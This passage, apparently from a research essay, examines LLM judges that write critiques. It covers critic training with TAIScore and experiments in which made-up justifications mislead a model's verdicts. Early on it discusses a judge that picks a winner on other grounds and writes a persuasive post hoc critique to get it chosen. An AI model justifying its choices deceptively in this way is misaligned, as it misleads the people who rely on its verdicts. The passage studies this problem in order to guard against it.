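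This would probably work mechanically, because people can usually tell from a critique which response it favours. Mikhailov and colleagues found this when they showed people critiques without the responses.

But the first model could still pick a winner on other grounds and write its critique to get that winner chosen. The final verdict would then depend entirely on the critique, even though the critique was a post hoc justification. The second model could not check the critique against the responses, like the readers in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment who could not see the story. Rewarding the first model whenever the second chose correctly might make its critiques more persuasive without making them more honest.

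Tapwal and colleagues tested locked-evidence instructions that come close to this design. The instructions require the judge to use only its notes, but the published prompt still includes both summaries, so nothing prevents the judge from looking at them again.

Another approach is to reward a critique for its effect on a revised answer. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic to advise another model, which they call the actor. Training the critic works as follows:

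1. The actor answers a request.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the answer.
3. The actor revises the same answer separately under each critique.
4. A grading model reads the request, the answer, the critique and the revision, and scores the critique from 1 to 10.

The score, called TAIScore, reflects whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor follows it, and whether that aspect of the answer improves. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring critiques more likely. The researchers also train the actor to prefer its improved revisions to its original answers and repeat both stages so that the critic keeps up with the actor.

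Scoring a critique only by whether the revision is better can give it too much or too little credit. A capable actor may fix a fault that the critique never mentioned, and a weak actor may fail to carry out good advice. Comparing several critiques of the same answer reduces this problem, since any improvement the actor would make anyway raises all their scores about equally. It doesn't remove the effect of chance differences between revisions. TAIScore tries to remove that too, but it relies on the grading model to judge whether the actor followed the advice.

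Kim and colleagues also changed the critic while keeping the answer and the actor the same. A grading model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the actor did not reliably follow them more closely or produce better revisions. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to a critique's effect. Using a larger actor with the same critique clearly improved the revisions.

An eight-billion-parameter critic trained on TAIScore produced better results than gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training. It also beat critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision or only for the quality of the critique. Training the critic together with the actor, Qwen3-8B, raised the actor's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72.

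A judge could earn a similar reward if its critique helped another model improve the losing response. This would favour critiques that are useful to the other model, but the judge could still choose the winner for reasons unrelated to the critique.

### When a judge should ignore its critique

If a judge's verdict depended entirely on its critique, the judge would follow the critique even when it was wrong. In one of Devasier's examples, the claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence stated that she had been confirmed but gave no date. A corrupted justification included a made-up confirmation date of 26 September, which led LLaDA to wrongly reject the claim.

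LLaDA's own justifications could mislead it in the same way. Devasier prevented it from giving a verdict until it had written a certain share of the justification:

| Share written before the verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter of the output was mostly formatting, so accuracy did not fall at first. After that, LLaDA often dropped a correct early verdict as errors built up in its justification.

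A judge that relies entirely on its critique is right only when the critique points to the right response, so if 80% of its critiques do, its accuracy is at most 80%. If the judge also rereads the responses and overrules half of the misleading critiques, its accuracy can rise to 90%. If it also mistakenly overrules one good critique in twenty, that figure drops to 86%.

A low $D$ is therefore not always a fault. The judge that chose A with probability 0.95 after one critique and 0.90 after the other may have recognized that the critique favouring B was false. If only one of two mathematical solutions is correct, no true critique can justify preferring the wrong one for its correctness, so a good judge should have a $D$ close to zero on that pair.

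A useful test would therefore measure the effects of true and false critiques separately. Suppose a judge initially chooses A with probability 0.90. If a critique points out a real, decisive fault in A that the judge had missed, the probability should fall, perhaps to 0.15. If the critique invents the fault, the probability should stay near 0.90.

Training could aim for the same pattern by giving judges a mix of sound and misleading critiques and rewarding the right verdict after both. EnGRICH's guided revision does part of this, since the judge has to check key points that may be wrong. But the revision happens only when every verdict in a group was wrong, so the judge never practices keeping a correct verdict after seeing a misleading critique.
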